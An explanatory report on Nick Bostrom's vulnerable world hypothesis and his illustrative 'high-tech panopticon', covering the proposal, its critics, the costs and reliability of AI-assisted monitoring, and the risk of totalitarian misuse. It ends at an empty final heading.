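# Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" and preventive policing in a vulnerable world

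## The danger that the surveillance is meant to stop

The "high-tech panopticon" is an imagined society in which everybody wears a recording device called a "freedom tag". Artificial intelligence and human officers monitor the recordings to stop acts of mass destruction before they happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered it as an illustration in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Global Policy*, without judging whether such a society would be desirable overall. He asked what could keep civilization going if some future invention let almost anyone devastate it.

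### Black balls and easy bombs

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, which has helped to limit nuclear weapons to a few states. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard cannot explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If physics is banned, the excluded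 students start guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad discover the method independently. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon others, and governments confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and continuous monitoring.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of its present "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and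 world output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Three features make up the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop prohibited acts before they happen. Murders, for example, still happen in well-run states that try to prevent them. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization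 even if doing so badly harmed them.

The panopticon is chiefly a response to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the few people willing to use it for mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. In his other types, powerful actors such as states have an incentive to use devastating weapons, many people each do slight damage that adds up, or a technology with a hidden risk causes disaster by accident. A more destructive technology can count as Type-1 even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive and the case might not qualify. If they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilization would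 probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Experiments will not settle the question. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone can explore, so people can only judge how plausible it is from what they already know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

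### The people who would do it

Bostrom calls the people who would carry out such acts the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them destroyed a city, civilization would not survive. They need not know one another or agree about anything. Some would act from ideological hatred or revenge, others from delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen.

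The threat of punishment does little to deter members of the residual. It deters people who weigh the penalty against the gains from the crime and decide the crime isn't worth it, but members of the residual are, by definition, willing to accept very severe consequences. Even certain capture would not stop them, and it would come after the city had been destroyed. A society can live with some undeterred offenders when their crimes are ordinary, but not when the crime is destroying a city.

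The one-in-a-million figure is not based on data. Bostrom bases it on the general idea that human character varies so much that, for almost any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of people will choose it. He also draws an analogy with malicious hackers, some of whom have cut off a city's vital services for ransom, but concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

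Catherine Brewer (2022) examines this weakness in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good). Some would-be attackers want mass destruction as a means to something else, and governments can bargain with them. Those who want it for its own sake, such as members of a world-ending cult, form a much smaller group, and Brewer expects them to be less competent and less well connected. She also observes that terrible acts already look feasible and some people want to commit them, yet they keep not happening. Perhaps such acts are harder than they look, the people who want to commit them are less able than feared, or existing defences work better than we suppose.

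History so far supports her view. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither achieved mass destruction with them. But incompetence is a protection only while the task is difficult. At the easy end of the Type-1 range, where the task is as simple as connecting a battery to a piece of metal, even a cult that cannot enrich uranium could presumably succeed.

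The size of the residual matters more for some weapons than for others. Suppose the estimate is a hundred times too high, so that only 80 people remain. If each of them destroyed a city, the disaster would be unprecedented but might still kill less than 15 per cent of humanity. With a pathogen that kills billions, one person would be enough to pass that threshold. Brewer's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that are fairly hard to use or fairly limited in effect, and weakest for the ones that worry Bostrom most.

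### Why milder measures fall short

Before discussing surveillance, Bostrom examines the alternatives and asks whether any of them would give general protection against both foreseen and unforeseen inventions.

Giving up technological development altogether would mean ending inventive work nearly everywhere on Earth. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it succeeded, the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He instead favours "differential technological development", which slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones, and he names laser enrichment of uranium as something researchers should leave alone. This approach gives people more time to prepare, but it does not solve cases where defence stays much harder than attack.

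Bostrom guesses that a programme that halved the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill a million people, it may be about as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or 1.2 billion of 8 billion people. At a million deaths per attacker, 1,200 attackers would reach that total; at ten million each, 120 would; at a hundred million, 12; at a billion, two. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would still leave enough in every case. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between its old size and its new one, which is a small part of a range covering several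 powers of ten.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2024 reply in *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says he still thinks work on motives is worthwhile. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of the residual, so deradicalization could shrink it and gain some time. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The story makes the mechanism believable but gives no indication of how many such people there are.

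Secrecy faces Szilard's dilemma, and even if a secret is kept perfectly, others can still make the same discovery. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best. He notes that when scientists debated whether to withhold certain results on avian flu, the controversy drew more attention to the work than quiet publication would have.

Restricting materials works well against some threats, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere by the time somebody learns what they can do, as with glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence fails for the reason already given. Caution by one laboratory or country does almost nothing about a technology that thousands of other people can use. A risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to take another measure.

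The remaining option is to watch for preparations and interrupt them. The policing would have to be extremely reliable, because with the worst technologies even one missed attempt could be catastrophic.

Bostrom suggests that anyone trying to protect civilization in practice might prudently begin with narrower measures. His clearest example is screening laboratory staff. A biological black ball might at first require specialized equipment and training, so for several years only people in a particular type of laboratory could use it. Screening those people could then significantly reduce the risk while governments prepared something more lasting. He would also have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, rather than let anyone buy a synthesis machine, and have biotech suppliers check their customers more strictly.

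The United States already requires institutions to vet staff who have access to dangerous pathogens. Bostrom objects that bad actors can choose a country with laxer rules, and that the controls focus on samples of microbes when the danger lies increasingly in information and technique. His larger reservation is that targeted measures cover only some scenarios, perhaps only for a while. That is a fair objection to relying on them alone, but it does little to establish how much of the danger they would remove, which depends on whether the next black ball is likely to come from biology or from a field nobody is watching.

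### Antidotes and maps

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) looks to more technology for protection. He argues that dangerous inventions generally have antidotes. Cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immunity could all reduce the harm from bioterrorism. Even nuclear weapons that were easy to make would do less damage if buildings were blast-resistant and homes were widely scattered.

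If every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn, it helps to draw more than one ball at a time. Drawing one at a time is safe only if the antidote comes out before the black ball, whereas drawing two at a time is also safe if they come out together. On Tabarrok's account, drawing faster helps too, because it shortens the time between a black ball and its antidote.

Nielsen partly agrees. How dangerous a technology is depends on what surrounds it. Fire, for example, is far easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws. But he notes that much of safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and that markets undersupply such goods. If so, speeding up research in general could hasten profitable but dangerous technologies more than it hastens unprofitable remedies.

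Bostrom's paper contains two replies to the antidote argument. The first is that an antidote may not exist. He suspects that no technology can protect against nuclear weapons, and he allows that destruction might in some cases keep the advantage over protection even at "technological maturity", when humanity has attained nearly all the capabilities it ever could. Tabarrok assumes that civilization is stable at that stage, which amounts to assuming that antidotes exist.

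His other reply is that faster research may still be too slow. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anybody could use it to kill millions, leaving only hours or days to respond. Doubling the pace of research would cut a ten-year wait for an antidote to five years, which is still far too long, and somebody would then have to manufacture the antidote and get it to people. Tabarrok's case is much stronger where a weapon takes years to become easy to make, but nobody knows how common such cases are. Even then, an antidote to one pathogen protects only against that pathogen, whereas Bostrom wants a general capacity to deal with whatever comes out of the urn.

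The lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that the urn is safe either, as Tabarrok's calculations illustrate. Even if every batch of 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007 per cent chance of disaster, the world would have about an even chance of producing a billion inventions without a catastrophe. Tabarrok thinks that, on current growth, the world might produce 3 billion inventions a year by 2200. At the same rate of risk, it would then have roughly a 12 per cent chance of getting through a single year without a catastrophe. He means the rate as an upper bound rather than an estimate, and many more safe inventions by then would lower the bound.

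Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies before they are invented by mapping which inventions make others possible, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Researchers could draw the map from patents, expert surveys, forecasting models and "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics permits but nobody can build yet. They could then mark the dangerous branches and avoid developing them. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's policies. It would help the targeted ones, whose major weakness is that somebody has to know what to target.

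Ćirković himself raises the obvious worry that the inventions nobody predicts are those with the weakest links to existing knowledge. He answers with a list of things that experts wrongly declared impossible, and admits that this does not prove the map feasible. A thought experiment of Nielsen's illustrates the difficulty. It describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium, each grain under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen fire, but a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight, and the blaze would spread across the surface. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this danger until they understood a great deal of chemistry, and by then any of them could start the fire.

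A map of dangerous technologies would have the same defect as Szilard's warning to his colleagues. Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can increase it by spreading dangerous information. A map accurate enough to keep careful researchers away from a black ball would also show the apocalyptic residual where to find it.

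## How the freedom tag and its monitoring would work

Bostrom describes the freedom tag as a slightly more advanced version of devices that people already wear or carry, such as offenders' ankle tags, police body cameras, the trackers some parents put on their children, and mobile phones. It hangs around the neck and has microphones and cameras that point in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system.

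### From the kitchen table to the monitoring station

Suppose nuclear bombs are as easy to make as in the "easy nukes" story, and a man sits down at his kitchen table with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. His tag films the table, records the sound, and continuously uploads both to the cloud in encrypted form. AI interprets the recording in real time, classifying his activity, his hand movements, nearby objects and other situational cues.

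If the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", one of several vast office complexes staffed around the clock. (Bostrom called them "freedom centers" in a 2019 TED talk, according to *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell.) A "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens, listens through headphones and decides what to do. The mildest response is to ask the wearer over an audio link for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a police rapid response unit. In the small fraction of cases where a wearer continues after repeated warnings, the police may arrest the wearer or the authorities may impose some other penalty.

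Encrypting his messages would not help the man. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break the encryption, because they could watch what people type and what appears on their screens.

In Bostrom's sketch, people may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them instead. These places include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles, so most homes, offices and cars would have their own recording equipment.

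To protect privacy, the system automatically blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors closely monitor everything the officers do. These measures would restrain a prying officer more than they would restrain a government that controlled the whole system.

Bostrom stresses that the details are only illustrative. Mixed-reality glasses could replace the necklace, and the device could offer its wearer useful services besides watching them. Members of the public could also do some of the officers' work. In that version, the system removes identifying details from a suspicious recording and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who have a duty to watch it and vote. If at least 10 per cent vote to investigate, the authorities receive the recording with those details restored.

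With a threshold this low, the vote can detect some threats that most viewers would miss. If each viewer independently had a one-in-five chance of recognising a real threat, at least ten of the hundred would recognise it more than 99 per cent of the time. If the chance were only one in twenty, because the preparations looked innocent to anyone without special training, the vote would reach ten about 3 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, if a fifth of the public finds an innocent person's hobby alarming, almost every flagged recording of it will reach the authorities.

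A more limited version would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Bostrom suggests this as a substitute for jailing them, which he thinks the public might support after the loss of a few great cities, even if a hundred innocent people were jailed for every genuine plotter. Tagging them would be far less cruel than jailing them, and far cheaper than tagging everyone. But it protects against plotters only if they are on the list, and people who want to blow up a city to see what would happen may have given nobody a reason to put them there.

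### What the system has to recognise

Bostrom writes that whether surveillance could stop an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour society does not want to prohibit. He finds it plausible that a state making the fullest use of the technology available in 2019 could deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

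Monitoring would have a relatively good chance of catching a five-person team that needs a year to make a pathogen. The team's five tags would produce thousands of hours of recordings, and a single well-founded alarm at any point could be enough.

The man at the kitchen table is much harder to stop. If he needs ten minutes to assemble the bomb and the officer takes five to review the recording, the police have at most five minutes to reach him, which leaves no time for repeated warnings. His materials, a battery, metal and glass, are also in every kitchen, and presumably in the freedom tag itself. A government could make the preparations easier to recognise by banning batteries, so that handling one was suspicious, but then everybody would have to live without them.

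### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the yearly cost of monitoring one person fell to around US$140, the whole world could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the system would cost at any date.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The world had 7.78 billion people in 2019 and 8.22 billion in 2025, according to World Bank data in *Population, Total for World*, a FRED table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output both at market exchange rates and at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

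| Year | Bill at $140 a person | Share of world GDP, market exchange rates | Share of world GDP, purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.09 trillion | 1.23% | 0.77% |
| 2025 | $1.15 trillion | 0.97% | 0.55% |

When the paper appeared, the claim held at purchasing-power parity and narrowly failed at market rates. By 2025 it held on both measures, partly because of inflation, which also means that $140 buys less than it did. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of chips and cameras, which countries trade internationally, while purchasing-power parity is probably better for estimating the cost of local staff.

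It is much less clear that $140 would be enough. That is 1.6 cents an hour to pay for the device, data transmission, storage, computing, officers, response units, and the sensors in buildings and vehicles. Bostrom argues that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall even if it never prevented a catastrophe. If it worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He adds that greater social trust might also allow beneficial practices to grow.

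### How many attackers could get through

Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" but doesn't give a figure. The worked example below is this report's own, though it uses his assumptions about the attackers.

Suppose that the apocalyptic residual consists of 8,000 people who each make one attempt, and that devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. Suppose also, in line with Bostrom's guess, that each successful attacker would kill between 1 million and 8 billion people, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range is equally likely.

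If *n* attackers get through, they cause devastation when each kills at least 1.2 billion ÷ *n* people. The share of cases below that level is log(1,200 ÷ *n*) ÷ log(8,000).

| Attackers caught | Attackers who get through | Deaths per attacker that bring devastation | Cases without devastation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 1.5 million | about 5% |
| 99% | 80 | 15 million | about 30% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 150 million | about 56% |

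Stopping 90 per cent of attackers prevents devastation here in only one case in twenty, though a police force that caught the same share of murderers before they struck would be remarkably effective. Each tenfold cut in the number of attackers who get through raises the chance of preventing devastation by about 26 percentage points. Even the cases that don't count as devastation could be horrific, since eight attackers who killed 100 million people each would fall short of the threshold.

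In about a fifth of the cases on this scale, a single attacker can kill 1.2 billion people. If each of the 8,000 tried once, the system could miss only about one attacker in 800,000 to keep the chance of any success down to 1 per cent. If another 8,000 people tried every year for fifty years, it could miss only about one in 40 million to keep the chance at 1 per cent over the whole period.

These results depend heavily on the size of the residual, which is a guess. If only 80 people would make the attempt, catching 90 per cent of them leaves eight, the same number as catching 99.9 per cent of 8,000. If one success among those 80 is enough for catastrophe, the tolerable rate becomes one miss in about 8,000 attempts. That is still very demanding, but people who doubt there are many would-be destroyers have good reason to think a much less reliable system would do.

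### The false alarms

A system can usually catch more attackers by flagging more innocent people. Suppose the software wrongly flags each wearer once a year, or once every 5,800 waking hours or so. That would be impressively accurate, but it would still produce over 22 million reviews a day. At five minutes each, the reviews would fill about 230,000 eight-hour shifts, or one officer on duty each day for every 35,000 people.

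Five minutes of an officer's time per wearer per year would use very little of the $140, so the world could afford it. But with one false alarm per wearer per day, the reviews would fill some 85 million shifts a day, and officers' pay alone would use up the $140 at any wage above about $4.60 an hour.

Even if each tag gave only one false alarm a year, and all 8,000 attackers set off an alarm in the same year, there would still be about a million false alarms for each real one. An officer who reviewed 96 recordings a shift and worked 230 shifts a year would come across an attacker about once in 46 years, which is longer than most careers.

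It is hard to stay alert in such conditions. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of whether AI can give timely safety warnings on live video, cites earlier research that found repeated false alerts reduce trust and cause alarm fatigue. Airport screeners face a similar problem, so airports insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images they see, and a monitoring station could do something similar. Officers' mistakes would also add to the software's. If the software flags 99.9 per cent of attackers and officers correctly judge 99 per cent of those, the system catches only 98.9 per cent. The citizens' vote would instead spread the work, with each person watching about 100 recordings a year. At five minutes each, that would take a little over eight hours.

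### What existed by 2026

By 2026 many of the parts existed separately, including wearable cameras, which were on sale in smart glasses. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of such glasses as platforms for AI, cites research on the tension between wearers and the bystanders they film. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), another survey, covers AI that interprets video from the wearer's point of view, including how hands interact with objects. Some of the work it cites detects mistakes in step-by-step tasks by looking for departures from a known procedure. A freedom tag's software would have a task close to this, but it would have to recognise a dangerous procedure without knowing in advance what the wearer meant to do.

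Accuracy was a serious weakness. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tested whether AI models could watch live first-person video, in daily life and in laboratories, and remember useful things without being asked. It found them "far from reliable". They picked the right moment only when the scoring allowed a loose window of time, and they struggled with precision and with keeping track of events over long periods. These results suggest that one false alarm a year was still far off, because a model with poor precision raises many false alarms for each correct one. They do not give an error rate for the panopticon, since helping somebody remember things is a different task from spotting a bomb-maker.

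*PaSBench-Video* sets a task closer to the tag's. As a video plays, a model has to give its first warning within a window that human annotators have marked, identify the source of the danger, and stay silent if the video is harmless. The task covers safety risks in general rather than people trying to conceal what they are doing.

Analysing the video also took a lot of computing power. *MoG-VLM* (2026), a system for detecting unusual events in surveillance video, processed 36 to 44 frames a second on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, which is roughly enough for one ordinary surveillance camera. At that rate, monitoring everyone's tag would take more than 8 billion such chips, even if each tag had only one camera.

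Engineers can cut costs by running the large models less often. *ReactVAU* (2026) calls the cost of checking every frame with a large model prohibitive, so it uses a light filter and runs the large model only when something seems odd. If unusual events made up 5 per cent of the video, it projects that the large model would run 95 per cent less often. Real plotting would be far rarer than that, so the saving could be greater. But the large model never examines an attack that the filter overlooks. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that its system, which examined only a sparse sample of frames, could miss brief events that fell between them. That trade-off may be sensible for ordinary security cameras, but much less so for a system that can tolerate only one miss in 800,000.

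In 2019 Bostrom thought that falling prices for cameras, data transmission, storage and computing might soon make the system affordable, and AI has since become much cheaper for the same level of performance. If the computing for a freedom tag cost a hundred times too much, and its price fell tenfold a year, it would become affordable in two years. That rate is an assumption, not a measurement from video surveillance, and there is no reason to expect the cost of cameras, data transmission and police officers to fall as fast.

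The closest equivalent to a monitoring station is probably the "real-time crime center". NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes the software behind these centres, which lets American police combine immense amounts of data and greatly extends their reach. At the centre in Irvine, California, an officer watches video on several screens, much as a freedom officer would. Police in London and elsewhere also use live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watch list and alerts officers on the spot. A match shows only that a wanted person may be nearby, whereas the freedom tag would have to detect what someone is preparing to do.

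When police do try to judge behaviour, their categories can be loose. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reported on 1,200 search records from the camera network of Flock, a company that supplies American police. Officers had used "loitering" labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. A person waiting for a friend may look exactly like a person watching a building before a burglary. Bostrom raises this difficulty when he asks whether preparations can be told apart from permitted behaviour. The legal limits on such searches were also unsettled. Lartey (2025), in *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, wrote that regulators were struggling to keep pace with police use of AI.

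These systems mostly cover streets and other public places, so a plotter can avoid them by going indoors. The freedom tag would also monitor people indoors, so a determined attacker would have to defeat the system itself, by hiding from its sensors, making the preparations look ordinary or taking a job at a monitoring station. The software's accuracy in tests on people who are not trying to fool it is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against attackers. Evasion would also make the reliability figures above less trustworthy, because they are calculated as if each attacker's chance of escaping detection were independent of the others'. If one attacker found a method that worked and published it, a system that had been catching 99.9 per cent of attackers could miss everyone who had read about it.

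## When Bostrom thinks it could be justified, and the risk of totalitarian rule

Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Those other reasons could make it wrong to build even a surveillance system that would stop every attack, and Bostrom doesn't say whether anyone should build one. The strength of the reason he gives is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who puts that probability at 2 per cent should give the reason about a tenth of the weight that someone at 20 per cent gives it.

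Bostrom says this reason favours only a capacity to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large supermajority of the population very strongly condemns. Destroying a city is such an act, but a government that wanted to stop people from attending a banned protest would need another justification.

This limit on the argument does not restrict how the equipment could be used. Software that can learn to recognise bomb-making can presumably also learn to recognise leaflet-printing. Bostrom's suggestion that the system might pay for itself also assumes a wider use, because the savings come from preventing ordinary crime. Most people strongly condemn many ordinary crimes, but not all of them, and a government that has already paid for the cameras can start monitoring another offence at very little cost.

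### Whether the paper is a recommendation

After Bostrom's TED talk in April 2019, Cherwell reported that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance. Bostrom told the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it describes what a general ability to survive a black ball would require.

Many readers still take it as a recommendation. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) is a critique of how scholars study threats to human survival. In it, Cremer and Kemp call universal surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution" and warn that aspiring autocrats could exploit such ideas. They cite the "Policy Implications" box at the front of the 2019 paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need real-time worldwide surveillance.

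Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum had already argued over an earlier version of their critique, under Cremer's 2021 post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One called their account of Bostrom misleading because it left out his hedges. Someone defending the critique replied that his intentions didn't matter, only how readers would take the idea, since he had published it in a policy journal and promoted it in popular media. Another commenter thought that such a text should either be clearly labelled as philosophy or, if meant to guide policy, discuss the history of totalitarian surveillance at length.

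Ćirković sides with Bostrom and says the proposed measures raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. Tabarrok faced a similar complaint about his own post and answered that the paper is unclear about how far it recommends surveillance.

The phrase "preferred solution" misdescribes the paper. Bostrom writes that he offers no judgement on the overall balance, and that his saying little about the objections does not imply they are weak. The complaint about emphasis is fairer, because he explains the pro tanto qualification in the body of the paper but leaves it out of the box, which may be all a busy official reads.

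### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues against waiting to build the system until a black ball appears. He says it would take many years to build, and longer to win political support, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that a government could in theory develop the capacity in advance and at first use it only lightly.

Bostrom describes two political routes to the panopticon. The first is a gradual increase in surveillance. Monitoring helps companies target advertising and set prices, police prevent child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and authoritarian governments suppress opponents, so each has a reason to add a little more. Eventually, full surveillance might be only one small step away. Garfinkel describes the same trend in *The Future of Surveillance*, with governments collecting more data about individuals and getting better at analysing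 it.

The other route is a crash programme, launched after some danger has become clear enough to frighten governments. Bostrom predicts that a frightened public would then support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. A government without universal monitoring might imprison anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. That threshold roughly matches the hundred-to-one ratio, since 99 of every 100 people with exactly a 1 per cent chance would be innocent. With 8,000 plotters, the policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom also mentions a milder version that only keeps suspects away from the necessary materials. He adds that without such clear evidence of danger, the will to act may never appear.

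A crash programme would come too late to save the first cities, while gradual drift could produce a surveillance system without anyone having designed safeguards.

Keeping the system on standby also has a practical difficulty. It could start within hours only if everybody already had a tag and most buildings and cars already had sensors. The software and the officers would have had no practice at full scale, and Bostrom says that nobody could make such a system fully reliable overnight. Regular full-scale drills would help, but they would regularly put the whole population under full surveillance, so the system would not really be on standby.

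### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom concedes that the high-tech panopticon could do great harm. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion. Followers of a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose their views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs or unusual habits could no longer stay anonymous. People who thought everything they did was being recorded might also become guarded and conventional.

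Keeping the system on standby would not remove these dangers. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities activate only with a warrant and use scrupulously for many years. Sanchez warned that such a system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and would be too powerful in the hands of people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building the system creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

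Bostrom adds in his notes that a ruler who kills a large part of the population today usually provokes revolt and wrecks the economy. An AI police force that could crush any resistance and robots that could replace workers would weaken both deterrents. He thinks the ruler would often have less motive for mass killing too, since the ruler could stay in power without it and would have plenty of wealth to share. That might make massacres less likely, but it would not limit how long the ruler stayed in power.

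In a post for Econlib (2008) about his chapter on "the totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. In another Econlib post (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long, and asked whether that was inherent to such regimes or an accident.

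According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession. A worldwide panopticon would have no foreign enemies, and resistance to it would be extremely hard to organise. Its rulers would still die, but their successors would inherit the tags and the monitoring stations. If past totalitarian states ended mainly for these reasons, the fact that they were short-lived is little evidence of how long this one would last.

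Governments have often kept and extended powers they took in an emergency. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its provisions broadly underpin the country's present surveillance network, including PRISM, the National Security Agency programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Cremer and Kemp also find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The freedom tag would be far more intrusive than anything the agency had, so this record is weak evidence of what the tag could detect, but it suggests that a government may keep a surveillance system for years without showing that it works. The loitering searches that Corvin found in the records of Flock's camera network are a more recent example of surveillance being put to petty uses.

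### Safeguards, and starting in a calm period

Bostrom's first reply is "structured transparency", in which the system would run only with the permission of several independent parties. Each decision-maker would receive only the information needed for the decision, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job well and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

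Brewer gives a small-scale working example. Police investigating a series of crimes may want to know which phones were near all of the scenes. They used to collect every number that had connected to the nearby masts, including those of people with no link to the crimes. The researchers Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford devised a way to compare the lists from each scene while they are still encrypted, so the police learn only the numbers that appear on every list.

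A freedom tag would have to judge whether something looks like an attack, which is harder than checking whether a number is on every list. The list check has an exact answer, but the judgment depends on a classifier that somebody has to train and update. Encryption could hide a recording until the classifier flagged it, but it would work just as well if a government had trained the classifier to flag dissidents. The protection would then depend on the independent parties' willingness to refuse.

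Suppose five bodies must all consent, and a would-be dictator has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each one. If those chances are independent, the dictator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of capturing all five. But a coup or a landslide election could give the dictator control of all five at once, in which case the number of bodies would make little difference. Requiring unanimity also slows the response to a real emergency. If each body independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing in time to switch on a standby system, the chance of all five doing so would be only about 77 per cent.

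Nielsen sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and real-world safeguards elsewhere. He offers no design, so the system remains a research aim.

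Bostrom is optimistic because hardly anybody has tried to build safeguards into surveillance. Most existing systems have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among people with different motives, and face no effective competition, so there are obvious improvements to make. He is also struck by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, but he acknowledges that Apple has no power of life and death over him. The panopticon's operators could send police, so the restraint of technology companies is weak evidence of how those operators would behave.

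Bostrom also replies that even if a well-intentioned project carried a significant risk of totalitarianism, it might lower the total risk by pre-empting a more dangerous project that somebody would otherwise start in a crisis. The Patriot Act gives this some support, since it became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, which left very little time to design safeguards. However, Bostrom assumes that the carefully designed system would replace one built in a panic. A government in a crisis might instead take over the careful system, remove its safeguards, and have working tags and monitoring stations from the first day.

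### Whether it would add to the danger

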